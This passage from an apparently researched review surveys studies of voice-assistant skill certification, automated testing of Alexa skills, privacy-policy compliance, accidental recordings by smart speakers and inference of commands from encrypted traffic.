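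### The ethics of deceiving reviewers

An experiment of this kind depends on deception. Cheng and colleagues didn't know whether people or software reviewed the skills, and they couldn't ask for consent without alerting the companies. They asked their university's ethics board to waive the need for consent from any human reviewers, and the board approved the experiments. They argued that they were studying the review process rather than individuals, and that the public benefit outweighed a minimal risk.

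Reviewers mostly risked hearing something offensive, and the spoken warnings reduced that risk. The risk to the public depended on how quickly the researchers removed the forbidden content after each approval. They left a harmless version of each skill in the store for a few days to watch its usage figures. Some members of the public enabled these skills, but the figures indicated that none of them had heard the forbidden content.

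Without Amazon's cooperation, researchers have no obvious way to get the same evidence with less deception. When a published skill breaks the rules, an outsider can't tell whether it passed review in that form or changed afterwards. To know what the reviewers were given, researchers have to submit a test skill themselves.

### False names and dormant questions

Lentzsch and colleagues submitted fewer skills and looked for specific gaps in Amazon's vetting. They opened developer accounts under the names of well-known companies, and Amazon published their skills as the work of Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings. It objected only to the name Philips. A customer who trusted one of these names might give the skill the password to a real account.

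They also showed how a developer could exploit the freedom to change server code after approval. A skill can receive an answer only if its approved configuration includes a matching intent, so a developer who wants to ask for telephone numbers later must include that intent before approval. The team built a trip planner with an intent for telephone numbers that nothing in the conversation triggered. After Amazon approved it, the team changed the server code so that the skill offered to text the itinerary and asked for the user's number.

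Amazon's *Security Requirements for Alexa Skills* address a different danger. For example, they require a developer's own server to present a valid certificate, which helps protect data on its way to the skill but does not limit what the skill may ask users.

### Which skill opens when several share a name

Amazon allows skills to share an invocation name. Lentzsch and colleagues counted 9,948 skills in the US store that shared their invocation name with another skill, including 81 called "space facts". Alexa automatically enables a matching skill when someone asks for it, so users may not know whose skill they have opened. Amazon doesn't publish how Alexa chooses among skills with the same name.

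To find out, Lentzsch and colleagues took pairs of skills that had the same name but different developers. They generated each command, such as "Alexa, start unicorn facts", with Amazon's text-to-speech service and played it to an Echo through a loudspeaker. According to their slides on the method, the program then waited five seconds, played "Alexa, stop" and then "Alexa, exit", and downloaded the account's activity log to see which skill had opened. They repeated this on three new accounts with no history and counted a pair only if the same skill opened on all three.

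Alexa opened the skill with more ratings in 40 of 50 pairs, or four times as often as its rival. The paper describes such skills as 16 times more likely to open, but 16 is the odds ratio, (40/10) ÷ (10/40). The statistical test also counts each pair twice, once for each skill, which overstates the certainty. This makes little difference with a split of 40 to 10, but it matters for the paper's claim that the average rating decides between skills with equal numbers of ratings. The odds ratio there implies a split of 19 to 10, and tossing a fair coin 29 times would give a result at least that uneven about one time in seven.

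A skill may have more ratings because Alexa opens it, since the skill then appears in the user's app, where it is easy to rate. Lentzsch and colleagues tested whether ratings determine which skill Alexa opens by publishing two skills of their own under one name. Alexa opened the newer one, which asked for the user's country. Twelve volunteers then rated the older one, but after two weeks Alexa still opened the newer one. Skills with the same name typically differed by about three ratings, so twelve should have been enough to change which skill opened if the number of ratings determined it.

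That was a single pair, but it casts doubt on a warning from Cheng and colleagues. They typed the names of ten groups of skills into the simulator, saw that the skill with the most reviews opened first, and concluded that an attacker might use fake reviews to hijack requests. Both studies found this correlation, but the only attempt to exploit it failed.

Lentzsch and colleagues also searched for skills that imitated the names of others. They found 85 pairs whose names sound nearly identical, such as "flick finder" and "flic finder", but no systematic abuse. In several cases developers had copied the names of their own skills, probably to make the skills more likely to be opened. Amazon may already have removed the malicious cases.

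### The companies' replies and later evidence

Amazon and Google both acknowledged Cheng and colleagues' report. Amazon said it had added checks to certification. Google promised to keep improving, removed the children's action that broke its policy and paid the researchers a reward. The team also noticed that Google had withdrawn a data type that let an action capture anything a user said.

Amazon was less receptive to Lentzsch and colleagues' findings. It dismissed the security claims, according to Threatpost (2021). A spokesperson said that Amazon monitors live skills and that any offending ones it identifies are "blocked during certification or quickly deactivated". "Quickly" is hard to reconcile with the 107 skills whose privacy policies were still broken almost a year after researchers reported them, unless Amazon doesn't deactivate skills for a missing or useless privacy policy.

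Edu and colleagues found some signs of improvement in their follow-up. Of the permission-requesting skills that joined the store between 2019 and 2020, 52 per cent had complete policies, compared with 64 per cent of those that joined over the next year. The rise might reflect stricter review or better-informed developers, and they suggested repeating the test submissions to find out. Only the Alexa half could be repeated now, since Google has closed its store.

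Abdi, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant*, analysed interviews with 27 developers, who described certification as arbitrary and inconsistent. Some believed that knowing someone inside the company helped, and several had found ways to reduce how much of their app the reviewers checked. The interviews can't show how many bad skills passed certification, but they suggest that ordinary developers were already using subtler versions of Cheng and colleagues' counter.

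## Automated conversations with third-party skills

Researchers have written programs that type to skills in the simulator, answer the skills' questions and save the replies. *SkillDetective*, one of the largest surveys, tested 54,055 Alexa skills and flagged 6,079, or about one in nine. Most of these broke rules about the text on their store pages, which anyone could check without a conversation. Roughly 600 skills, about 1 per cent of those tested, had problems that appeared only in conversation.

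All the surveys in this section used the simulator, although Amazon's developer agreements don't allow researchers to test other people's skills there.

### How the program holds a conversation

A skill's store page lists up to three sample utterances. The program copies these, types one into the simulator to open the skill and reads the reply. It works out whether the reply is a question and, if so, what kind, then types an answer and saves the response. When the conversation ends, the program opens the skill again and gives a different answer at a point where more than one was possible.

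*SkillDetective* distinguishes five types of question. A yes/no question is one like "Are you in the car?", and an instruction question is one like "Say your name." A selection question offers a list of options, while an open-ended question, such as "What is your mother's name?", leaves the answer to the user. A mixed question combines types, as when a skill lists three options and then asks which one the user wants. Anything else the skill says is a statement, which needs no answer and ends that line of conversation.

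The program recognizes these types by grammar, labelling each word by its part of speech and looking for the closest match among about 1,200 examples that the researchers had labelled by type. In their illustration, the new question is "How old is your mother?" The stored question "How old are you?" contains ten sequences of one or more neighbouring part-of-speech labels, and four of them also occur in the new question, for a similarity of 0.4. Two stored yes-or-no questions score 0.07 and 0.1, so the program treats the new question as open-ended.

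It then needs an answer that the skill will accept. For a selection question, it extracts the options from the skill's output. For an open-ended question, it looks up a keyword such as "name" in an invented user profile. Mixed questions are harder, so the researchers trained a small neural network on questions and answers from code that developers posted on GitHub.

Ordinary chatbots of the time were poor at conversing with skills. The best result from the three the researchers tried was 61 per cent on yes-or-no questions and 11 per cent on mixed ones, compared with 100 and 89 per cent for their own program. Those chatbots were designed to talk with people, whereas a skill may accept only a few exact words.

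### A skill tree worked by hand

A hypothetical quiz skill for children begins by asking whether the child wants to play. If the child says yes, it offers farm animals or sea animals. If the child picks farm animals, the skill offers a choice between easy and hard. If the child picks sea animals, it asks for the child's name.

The program takes the first answer at each choice and stores the alternatives on a stack, a list from which it removes the newest entry first. In the first round it answers "yes" and stores "no". It then answers "farm" and stores the path "yes, sea". After it answers "easy" and stores "yes, farm, hard", the skill gives a fact about cows and the round ends. The program then restarts the skill and follows the newest stored path.

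| Round | Answers typed | What the skill does last | Unvisited paths, next one first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, farm, easy | Gives a fact about cows | (yes, farm, hard); (yes, sea); (no) |
| 2 | yes, farm, hard | Gives a fact about goats | (yes, sea); (no) |
| 3 | yes, sea, Amy | Asks for a name, then gives a fact about whales | (no) |
| 4 | no | Says goodbye | none |

The request for a name, which Amazon forbids in a children's skill, appears only in the third round. A tester who always gave the first answer would never see it.

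If a skill offers two answers at each of *d* successive questions, a full search takes 2ᵈ rounds. Two questions need a manageable four rounds, but seven need 128 and ten need 1,024. Some skills also reply differently when the program returns to the same point, which adds new branches to the tree. *SkillDetective* therefore went no deeper than seven replies for most skills.

### How long a store takes

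With that limit, the program spent an average of 5 minutes 13 seconds on each skill. For children's and health skills, the researchers used a slower mode that explored as much as it could and averaged 14 minutes 33 seconds. At 40 hours a week, testing 54,055 skills one after another would take more than two years (about 4,700 hours) at the faster speed and over six years at the slower speed.

Cheng and colleagues surveyed 755 skills for children by typing the inputs by hand. A person working through the whole store at a similar pace would still be testing long after the first results were out of date.

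A survey takes months even though programs can hold many conversations at once. Ahmad, Li and colleagues (*Eunomia*) ran the *SkillDetective* chatbot on four computers with 15 developer accounts and needed about four months in 2023 to get through 55,898 skills.

### What the first large surveys found

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced the first program of this kind in *SkillExplorer*. They tested 28,904 Alexa skills and 1,897 Google actions, and found that 1,141 of them, slightly under 4 per cent, asked for private information without following the stores' rules.

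They also reported 68 skills that continued to eavesdrop after the user had told them to stop. Because the test used a simulator, it could show only that a skill stayed open and went on accepting input after the stop command, not that a physical speaker would have kept recording.

*SkillDetective* widened the search from data collection to 52 store policies. The researchers ran the experiments between January 2020 and January 2021 and checked the flagged cases by hand. The table shows the main problems among the 6,079 skills. Some skills appear in more than one row.

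| Problem | Skills | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a good rating | 3,464 | Nearly all in the store description |
| Health skill had no medical disclaimer | 1,709 | Store description |
| Requested data by permission, with a missing or faulty privacy policy | 360 | Store page and policy |
| Asked for data in conversation, with a missing or faulty privacy policy | 280 | Conversation and policy |
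| Gave insulting, sexual or other toxic replies | 177 | Conversation |
| Collected health data | 159 | Conversation, or a permission in 82 cases |
| Collected personal data in a children's skill | 34 | Mostly conversation |

The first two rows account for as much as 85 per cent of the flagged skills. Of the 3,473 requests for good ratings, 3,452 were in store descriptions and 21 were in replies. One developer had put such a request in the descriptions of 305 skills. The missing disclaimers also concern store descriptions, because Amazon requires a health skill's description to state that the skill is no substitute for professional advice.

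The figure of roughly 600 is the sum of the cases that depended on conversation, including smaller groups such as 21 children's skills that directed users to outside websites or other content. It is approximate because the groups overlap. The researchers credit conversation with revealing 1,362 violations, but that figure counts violations rather than skills.

Conversation was most useful for finding undisclosed data collection. In the general categories, 480 skills asked users aloud for personal data without using Amazon's permission system, and 171 of them had no privacy policy. Studies of permissions, such as those by Edu and colleagues and by Lentzsch and colleagues, would have missed these skills.

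The toxic replies are harder to interpret. Software flagged 554 replies, and three researchers reviewed them and confirmed 208 as toxic. One of the 177 skills is called "Roast me", so a person who opened it presumably expected an insult. Twelve skills in the children's category are more troubling because they announced aloud that they contained mature content.

The same survey covered 5,583 Google actions and flagged 175, mostly for missing health disclaimers. One of these was Google's own "Nutrition Facts". The researchers tested fewer actions than skills partly because Google blocked their automated sign-in. When they reported their results, Google immediately removed 43 actions and paid them a reward, while Amazon thanked them for pointing out possible problems.

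### How much of each skill the programs reached

*SkillDetective* compares its program with the older SkillExplorer, which the researchers rebuilt from its published description. They ran both programs on two sets of skills whose replies they had mapped by hand.

On 64 simple skills, mostly ones that recite facts, the programs reached 87.3 and 86.5 per cent of the replies. The other 100 skills were more complex, and Guo and colleagues had identified them as collecting data. Each had about 40 possible replies, of which the new program reached 92.1 per cent and the rebuilt one 78.5 per cent. Some of the difference arose because the older method couldn't process audio. For example, a restaurant guide called "Baton Rouge Foodie" asked for a telephone number after five exchanges, one of which was a recording.

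This comparison probably favours the newer program. Its designers built both versions, and their reconstruction of the older one from a paper may lack some of the original's refinements. The percentages also depend on the hand-drawn maps, which may have missed replies.

When the researchers tested the same 100 skills by hand, only 61 still collected data. Their detector recognized 54 of the 61 from transcripts of these manual conversations, and the program found 50 when it held the conversations itself. Most of the misses therefore came from the detector failing to recognize requests for data that were in the transcript, and fewer came from conversation branches the program didn't explore.

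Ahmad and colleagues rechecked the same 2020 list in May 2023 and found that only 27 of the 100 skills still collected data. Some of the others had probably left the store and some had changed their questions. The decline shows how quickly a list of offending skills goes out of date, but it doesn't show that Amazon had acted against them.

The problems the programs found usually appeared early in the conversation. In *SkillDetective*, 53 per cent were in the skill's first reply and 78 per cent were within the first three. These percentages probably overstate how early problems appear, since the program stopped after seven replies in most skills and had little chance of finding later ones. Even so, 244 skills broke a rule in their first reply, so any reviewer who opened them would have heard the violation.

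### Skills made for children

*SkillBot* (Le, Huang and colleagues, 2022) focused on Amazon's children's category. The study collected 31,966 conversations from 3,434 skills and identified 28 skills, fewer than 1%, as risky. Eight had inappropriate content and 20 asked for personal information, usually a name.

Their results also show why a test should continue past the first reply. The problem appeared in the first reply for seven of the 28 skills, in the second or third for another 14, and later for the remaining seven, two of which needed 11 exchanges. For three skills, it appeared only after the program tried phrases from the longer instructions on the store page as well as the standard sample utterances.

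The total of 28 depends on some debatable judgements. Software flagged 33 skills for offensive language, and four researchers voted to keep eight. One of the eight told children a fact about pigs' orgasms, but another, "Fart Buttons", only played fart sounds. Among the 20 skills counted as asking for personal information, "Guess my age" told the child to write down an age and say "ready", so the child didn't give the skill the age, at least in that exchange.

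Le and colleagues showed some of the conversations to 232 American parents who owned an Echo. When asked to imagine their own child in the conversation, 43 per cent were uncomfortable with the offensive skills. Only 12 per cent were uncomfortable with the skills that asked for personal information, not far above the 6 per cent for ordinary skills. Parents may not realize that a child's answers go to an outside developer, so their lack of concern doesn't show that the requests are harmless.

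This study also provides the best evidence that the simulator is a fair substitute for a speaker. The researchers chose 100 skills at random, tried them by hand on an Echo Dot and compared the results with their program's transcripts. The results matched for 99 skills, although two of these played audio that the simulator couldn't transcribe. The remaining skill didn't respond to its own sample utterances, so they couldn't check it.

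### Comparing a skill's questions with its privacy policy

A skill may need a postcode, for example to give a weather forecast. Two studies therefore compared the data skills requested with what their privacy policies disclosed.

In *Scrutinizing Privacy Policy Compliance of Virtual Personal Assistant Apps*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) aimed to test the promises in skills' privacy policies as well as the questions skills ask. Their program, Skipper, first reads a skill's policy, then uses SkillExplorer, with an extension called Vitas, to get deep into the conversation. Vitas finds more things to say by taking phrases from the skill's documentation and asking the skill for help.

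Once there, Skipper types unprompted personal information, such as "I live in Brisbane", and treats the data as collected if the skill repeats "Brisbane" in a reply that isn't a refusal. It also types that the user is a child, or asks the skill to delete the user's data. If a policy says data is kept for only a limited time, up to 30 days in these tests, Skipper returns afterwards to check whether the skill still has the data. One skill whose policy didn't mention data retention greeted the returning user with the number of days until a 13th birthday.

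The researchers tried 61,505 skills, of which 24,250 ran, and reported 1,012 failures to comply with privacy policies. In 996 of these, the skill collected data it hadn't declared, and 889 of those skills had no usable policy. The other 16 were broken promises, eight about children's data, four about deletion and four about how long the skill kept data.

Skipper's count of 996 reports of undeclared data collection is probably too high. When two volunteers checked its results for 200 skills, only 10 of its 14 such reports were correct. If that rate held across the store, about 710 of the 996 would be correct, though 14 reports are too few for a reliable estimate. In one false alarm, a car dealer's skill suggested questions the customer could ask, including "What is your location?", and Skipper misclassified this as a request for the customer's location.

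The deletion cases are also weak evidence of wrongdoing. The four skills didn't confirm a request typed in conversation, but a policy can offer deletion to people who contact the developer. Three of the four policies gave contact details, and the fourth gave a link that didn't work. Testing can also miss violations because, as Xie and colleagues point out, a skill could reply that it didn't understand and store the information anyway.

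Ahmad and colleagues designed Eunomia to protect people while they talk to a skill. It compares each question the skill asks with the skill's privacy policy and, if the policy doesn't cover the request, tells the skill to stop. In tests this took an average of 1.14 seconds, usually less time than a person needs to answer. Because Eunomia checks skills as people use them, it can catch a skill that has changed since the last survey.

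They also used Eunomia to survey the store. Of the 55,898 skills, 931 asked for sensitive data, and 622 made at least one request that wasn't disclosed in a policy. Only 129 of the 622 linked to a policy. Eunomia counted a broad range of data as sensitive, including exercise habits and approximate location, so fewer of these skills might be objectionable under a narrower definition.

In January 2024 the researchers notified 28 developers. Three acknowledged the message within a week, and one of them opened a ticket to fix the problem. When the team checked again in February and May, the only change was that the developer who had opened the ticket had replaced an incomplete policy with a broken link.

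### Testers that use language models

Large language models have made it easier to keep a conversation going. *Alexa, Is Dynamic Content Safe?* (McClaran, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4 where earlier teams had used grammar rules. The study's program asked the model whether a skill's reply called for an answer and, if so, what answers would suit it. The program kept the unused suggestions and tried another one when the same reply came up again.

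They chose 10,407 of the store's most-reviewed skills and report getting more distinct replies and longer conversations than SkillBot did. Their program took about 101 seconds per skill, compared with an estimated 184 for SkillBot and 627 for SkillExplorer. The speeds aren't strictly comparable, because the teams used different computers and limits on conversation length.

The researchers studied dynamic content, meaning anything a skill says that can change without new code or another review, such as headlines from a news site. They searched the transcripts for words that suggest current information, and found that 34 per cent of the skills appeared to have dynamic content. They didn't compare a skill's replies over time to check whether they changed.

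The researchers used GPT-4 to help produce the transcripts but relied on word lists and older software to judge them. Their own detector identified 797 skills in which dynamic content was offensive, unsuitable for children or involved a request for personal data. When they added Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal information in text, the number rose to 5,120, nearly half the sample, although the conversations were the same. A headline percentage from this kind of study may therefore depend more on the detector than on the skills.

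Some of the offensive replies didn't come from the skill being tested. In several quiz and flashcard skills, the program typed "Alexa, what is the score" and received a news story about a man who had traced a giant penis on a map by walking with a GPS device. The quiz's developer didn't write that reply, but a child using the skill might well hear it.

The simulator also let the researchers see some of the files behind a skill. While a skill ran, they searched the simulator's web page for the addresses of images and recordings, many of which were in buckets (folders rented from a cloud company). They identified 365 buckets and reported that 84 per cent had faulty security settings. Most of these let anyone who knew a file's address open it, which is a mild fault for a picture or sound effect. The fault was more serious in three buckets, where strangers could add or delete files and so change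 what a skill plays.

The number of skills affected is doubtful. McClaran and colleagues report that 9,629 skills used at least one bucket, but only 7,212 skills in their sample opened, so at least 2,417 of the 9,629 never ran under their own names. The buckets attributed to those skills may have belonged to another skill that opened instead, or to the simulator page itself.

### Skills that never opened, or weren't the right ones

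Every survey's results depend on how many skills respond. In the 2025 sample, 3,195 skills didn't open, mainly because their invocation phrases no longer worked, even though the researchers had chosen skills with many reviews. Xie and colleagues couldn't run three-fifths of the skills in the store. The 1,012 problems they found amount to 1.6 per cent of all listed skills, but 4.2 per cent of those that ran. The second figure is more relevant to someone who opens a working skill.

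Skills that require a linked account are a larger gap. *SkillDetective* left them out, and 830 skills in the 2025 sample opened but couldn't continue without a linked account. This gap matters because most of the skills that Edu and colleagues linked by hand asked for personal data outside Amazon's permission system. Linking is hard to automate, since each skill may lead to a different website with its own registration form and terms of service.

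A tester may also reach the wrong skill without noticing. Le and colleagues found 4,487 phrases that two or more skills listed as a way to open them. They disabled every skill on their account, typed each phrase and checked what Alexa had enabled. In 2,430 cases, or 54 per cent, Alexa had enabled a skill that did not list the phrase. Testers who record each reply under the skill they meant to open will therefore attribute some replies to the wrong developers, unless they check which skill answered.

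Le and colleagues switched skills on and off automatically for that check through private web interfaces, which they had found by watching the traffic of Alexa's own pages. Amazon's license, however, limits developers to the interfaces Amazon designates. McClaran and colleagues used a simpler method, typing a command to disable each skill, but skills still interrupted one another when several conversations ran at once.

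Children, like the testers, can open the wrong skill when skills share a phrase. Of the shared phrases, 581 belonged to both a children's skill and a general one, and 157 of these opened a general skill. For example, a children's skill and a general skill both listed "Start human body quiz", and the general skill carried a warning about mature content.

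## Evidence from network traffic

Network traffic can show when a smart speaker sends a recording to the company's servers, even though encryption hides the words. Researchers have used this to check whether speakers record people who haven't addressed them. In tests from 2019 and 2020, the most error-prone speakers recorded by mistake about once every two hours when television or recorded speech was playing nearby, but the researchers found no sign of constant secret recording. Traffic patterns can also reveal what a person asked. In laboratory tests, software given the list of 100 possible commands identified the right one about 80 to 90 per cent of the time without decrypting the traffic.

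### What a router records

The researcher can leave the speaker unmodified and connect it to the internet through a Wi-Fi router they control, often a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer). All data between the speaker and outside servers then passes through the router, where a program such as tcpdump saves a copy of each packet, the small unit in which networks carry data.

Encryption leaves each packet's size, direction, timing and destination visible. *Fingerprinting Encrypted Voice Traffic on Smart Speakers with Deep Learning* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2020) represents a conversation as a sequence of packet sizes, positive for packets the speaker sends and negative for those it receives. In the paper's example, (20, 50, −250, 100) means the speaker sent packets of 20 and 50 bytes, received one of 250 and sent another of 100.

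The speaker also looks up server addresses by name, and these lookups are normally unencrypted. *Spying through Your Voice Assistants* (Ahmed, Sabir and Das, 2023) found that the wake word set off a burst of traffic to particular domains, such as avs-alexa-4-na.amazon.com for Alexa and dejavu.apple.com for Siri. Sometimes the name alone identifies the request. When Ahmed, Sabir and colleagues asked Alexa to play CNBC news, the device contacted a subdomain of cnbc.com (*PriVA-C*, 2026).

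More often the name reveals little. About 65 per cent of the commands in the 2026 study contacted a single Amazon endpoint. *Your Echos are Heard* (2022), an early version of Iqbal and colleagues' advertising study, found that 446 of 450 skills produced traffic to Amazon and only 31 produced traffic to unrelated companies. Amazon's servers can pass data on without the transfer being visible at the router, so a lack of direct contact with another company doesn't show that it received nothing.

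Passively capturing traffic on one's own network is the method least likely to fall under the terms on automation, but playing the sounds that trigger the traffic may be more likely to. Playing a television programme near an Echo gives Alexa no deliberate commands and differs little from leaving a television on in a living room. Wang and colleagues' equipment, however, played about 3,000 spoken commands a day, which raises the same doubts as any other script that plays commands through a loudspeaker.

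### Telling a recording from background traffic

An idle speaker still exchanges status reports and other routine messages with its servers, so a burst of outgoing data isn't necessarily speech. *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to distinguish speech from this routine traffic.

The researchers first left each speaker unused for a week as a control. From that week's traffic, they took the largest amount of data the speaker sent in any one second to the servers that handle voice requests. They then played short questions, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", at least 135 times to each speaker and found the smallest peak that any question produced. They set the threshold for detecting a recording halfway between these two figures.

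For the Echo Dot, the idle peak was 8.889 kilobytes per second and the smallest question peak was 15.455. The threshold was the midpoint, 12.172 kilobytes per second. If the Echo Dot later sent more than that in one second, the researchers counted it as a recording.

This threshold made no errors on the data used to set it, but its true error rate could be above zero. If a detector misses a fraction *m* of recordings, the chance that it catches 135 in a row is (1 − *m*)¹³⁵, which falls to 5 per cent when *m* is about 2.2 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 2.2 per cent. By the same reasoning, a week without a false alarm is compatible with one false alarm every 56 hours. These limits are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the data.

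As an independent check, a camera recorded when each speaker's light came on. The table compares the misactivations found on camera with those found in the traffic. Speeds are in kilobytes per second.

| Speaker | Highest idle peak | Lowest question peak | Threshold | Misactivations found by both camera and traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home Mini | 41.7 | 50.5 | 46.1 | 100% |
| Echo Dot | 8.9 | 15.5 | 12.2 | 94.6% (2nd generation), 97.6% (3rd) |
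| Invoke (Microsoft's Cortana) | 9.7 | 17.4 | 13.6 | 81.0% |
| Apple HomePod | 145.9 | 6.9 | 76.4 | Almost none |

The method failed for the HomePod because its routine traffic sometimes far exceeded the traffic from a question. No single threshold could separate them.

Amazon and Google also let customers see a history of their recordings, which matched the camera footage in at least 96 per cent of cases. In four cases a speaker lit up but the history had no entry, and for three of these the traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. Either the history was incomplete or the company received the audio without storing it. Four cases are too few to suggest systematic concealment, but a researcher who relied on the company's records would have missed them.

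### How often speakers record by mistake

For the main experiment, Dubois and colleagues put seven speakers in a cabinet insulated from outside noise and played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 Netflix series, more than a million words. They did this twice in the United States and twice in Britain, where the Invoke was not on sale. If a speaker lit up and the subtitles around that moment didn't contain its wake word, they counted it as a misactivation.

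The study's headline rate of 0.95 misactivations per hour is for the worst combination of speaker and programme, a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. Across all the American tests, the Invoke had the most distinct misactivations, 54, or about one for every two and a half hours of dialogue. Most misactivations lasted only a few seconds, but a tenth of the HomePod's lasted ten seconds or more, long enough to catch part of a conversation.

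In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber. They taped a light sensor over each speaker's indicator light and played 13 day-long samples of English television, news and recorded speech twice each. They then replayed a ten-second clip of every apparent trigger ten times, and two people checked that nobody in the clip had said the wake word or a related word.

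Over these 312 hours of audio, "Cortana" had 198 accidental triggers, "Alexa" 100, "Computer" 80, "Amazon" 67, "Echo" 43, "OK Google" or "Hey Google" 23 and "Hey Siri" nine. These totals cover all 13 samples, while the paper's discussion gives slightly lower figures for most wake words because it leaves out recordings of dinner parties.

The two studies found different speakers to be the most reliable. The HomePod did best among the English-language speakers in Schönherr and colleagues' tests but was among the worst in Dubois and colleagues', with 51 misactivations. Results for Amazon's wake words also differed. "Echo" had fewer than half as many triggers as "Alexa" in one study, but in the other, the second-generation Echo Dot had 53 misactivations with "Echo", more than any other combination of Amazon speaker and wake word. The studies used different audio, rooms and software versions,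 so neither ranking is a reliable guide to choosing a speaker.

The two studies also counted misactivations differently. Dubois and colleagues included those that happened only once, and found that most recurred in fewer than a quarter of their tests. Schönherr and colleagues kept only triggers that recurred in at least one of ten replays, which removed many chance events. This may partly explain why about three-quarters of their Amazon and Google triggers recurred in at least four replays.

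Over about three months, the Echo Dots became much less likely to respond to some clips that had triggered them in both early rounds. Dubois and colleagues suggest that Amazon's system was adapting to the audio it received. Chance may also account for the decline, because clips chosen for triggering a speaker twice will tend to trigger it less often later, even if the speaker doesn't change. However, the decline was stronger for the Echo Dots than for other brands, which gives the adaptation theory some support.

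Many triggers sound roughly like the wake word. "A lesson" woke Alexa, and "I'm sorry" woke a HomePod, whose wake phrase is "Hey Siri". Others are harder to explain, such as a car horn in *The Simpsons* that woke Alexa. Dubois and colleagues often couldn't reproduce a misactivation by reading the subtitles aloud, so the actor's voice and the background sound must have mattered too. Most speakers misactivated less often in the British tests than in the American ones, and almost never at the same moments. Differences in the software or the rooms could explain this.

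A misactivation doesn't always lead to a long recording. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft all check the wake word again on their servers, where a more powerful program can reject it. Schönherr and colleagues estimated from the speakers' lights that the servers also accepted about half of the false triggers for many wake words, though only eight of 197 for Cortana. Even when Amazon's server rejected a trigger, the Echo had already uploaded at least one or two seconds of sound. Until March 2025, Amazon offered customers an option to keep recordings off its servers.

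Both studies tested software from 2019 and 2020, so their counts are a poor guide to an Echo running Alexa+ or a speaker running Gemini for Home. The design would still work because it depends on when a speaker starts recording, not on what the assistant answers. Anyone repeating it would need new traffic thresholds because companies change their server names and background traffic.

### Inferring commands from encrypted traffic

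Wang and colleagues studied how much an eavesdropper could learn from the same packets. *A Smart Home is No Castle* (2017) had already shown that traffic rates revealed user activity on all four devices tested. Identifying the exact words was harder. To do this, researchers train a program on traffic from known commands, then use it to predict which command produced new traffic.

An earlier attempt to identify 100 Echo commands from network traffic, using ten samples of each, was right 33.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. Wang and colleagues collected 1,500 samples of each command and reached 92.89 per cent. Accuracy was still over 81 per cent when they used only traffic from the server, because Alexa replied in the same voice and with predictable text.

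Their eavesdropper was on the home's Wi-Fi network and could isolate the speaker's traffic. This is harder for an internet provider, because a home router usually gives all the household's devices one public address. Ahmed, Sabir and Das therefore built a program that first looks for the burst of traffic after a wake word, which it detected with about 99 per cent accuracy. It then uses the next minute of traffic to identify the command. With heavy web browsing in the background, the two steps together were about 80 per cent accurate for 100 Alexa commands.

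The program's mistakes often involved similar requests, such as adding bananas to a shopping list and removing milk from it. It also confused questions about where to find a therapist with questions about where to find a divorce lawyer. An eavesdropper could learn something sensitive about the household even from a wrong answer of that kind.

These percentages probably overstate the danger in an ordinary home. Each program chose from a fixed list of commands, whereas real users can say anything. Accuracy also varies with the data. When Ahmed and colleagues reran Wang and colleagues' method, it scored 89 per cent on the original recordings but 46.3 per cent on a new set of 100 Alexa commands. The accuracy of their own method fell from 95.7 to 80.3 per cent.

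The 2026 study used that newer method to identify 88 per cent of 100 Alexa commands. It reached 79 per cent from outgoing traffic alone, but the researchers played the same audio file each time they repeated a command. People vary their speed and wording, so their outgoing traffic should be less regular. The study's main contribution is a defence that sends data at steadier rates and adds dummy packets to disguise the real ones. This cut the eavesdropper's accuracy to 13 per cent.

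Assistants that generate their replies may also weaken the attack. If Alexa+ words the same answer differently each time, the incoming traffic will vary in length and lose some of the predictability that Wang and colleagues relied on. Requests that always lead to a distinctive server, such as a particular news broadcaster's, would still be easy to recognize.

### Reading the data before encryption

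To see what an assistant sends, researchers have to read the data before the device encrypts it. One way is to build an instrumented client, a modified program that acts as an Alexa device and keeps a log. Amazon publishes software for building Alexa into other products, and Iqbal and colleagues ran it on a Raspberry Pi with added code that saved each message. The log contained voice recordings and persistent identifiers for users and skills. At a router, this data appears only as encrypted packets.

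The results may not carry over to a retail Echo. The client couldn't run skills that stream music or podcasts, and it communicated only with Amazon, so a study based on it alone would have missed the connections that real Echos made to other companies. A retail Echo may also send information that Amazon's published software doesn't. *PriVA-C* has the same weakness, because its Alexa measurements come from a client of this type. The logging that makes the method useful also appears to breach Amazon's current requirements for such clients.

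Schönherr and colleagues got closer to the real product by gaining administrator access to a first-generation Echo bought in 2017. They made it save its encryption keys, which let them decrypt the traffic captured on the network.

The Echo scored each possible wake word from 0 to 1. A score above 0.57 turned on the light and started an upload, and this threshold dropped to 0.43 during music or a call. The Echo treated scores between 0.1 and the threshold as near misses and uploaded no audio for them. Its light was therefore a reliable sign that it was sending sound to Amazon. The packet patterns of most other speakers were consistent with the same rule. The exception was Xiaomi's speaker, which appeared to upload near misses with its light off.

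The decrypted traffic also showed, as the light could not, that the Echo compared sounds with a stored list of 50 audio fingerprints, mostly of Amazon's own advertisements, and regularly reported matches to Amazon. The list was meant to stop television advertisements from waking the device. Amazon could in principle use such reports to learn what a household watches, though the researchers found no evidence that it did.

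This is stronger evidence than an instrumented client can give, but it comes from one old model running October 2019 software. Repeating it on a current Echo would require finding a way to bypass its security, which Amazon's terms forbid.

### Traffic that stays inside the home

A capture on the internet side of the router misses messages between devices in the same home. *In the Room Where It Happens* (Girish, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studied this local traffic using laboratory recordings, decoy devices and data that volunteers contributed from their homes. According to the study's slides for RIPE, a forum for network operators, 43 of the 93 devices tested sent messages directly to another device. Amazon, Google and Apple products communicated with others of the same brand.

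Many devices also announce themselves to the whole network so that others can find them, and these announcements are often unencrypted. They can include permanent identifiers, which in combination can single out one household among millions, according to CCC's summary of the talk *In the Room Where It Happens*. Girish and colleagues found that some of this information reached remote servers, potentially for tracking. A company could therefore learn from another device or a phone app which speaker a household owns, even if the speaker never contacts that company.

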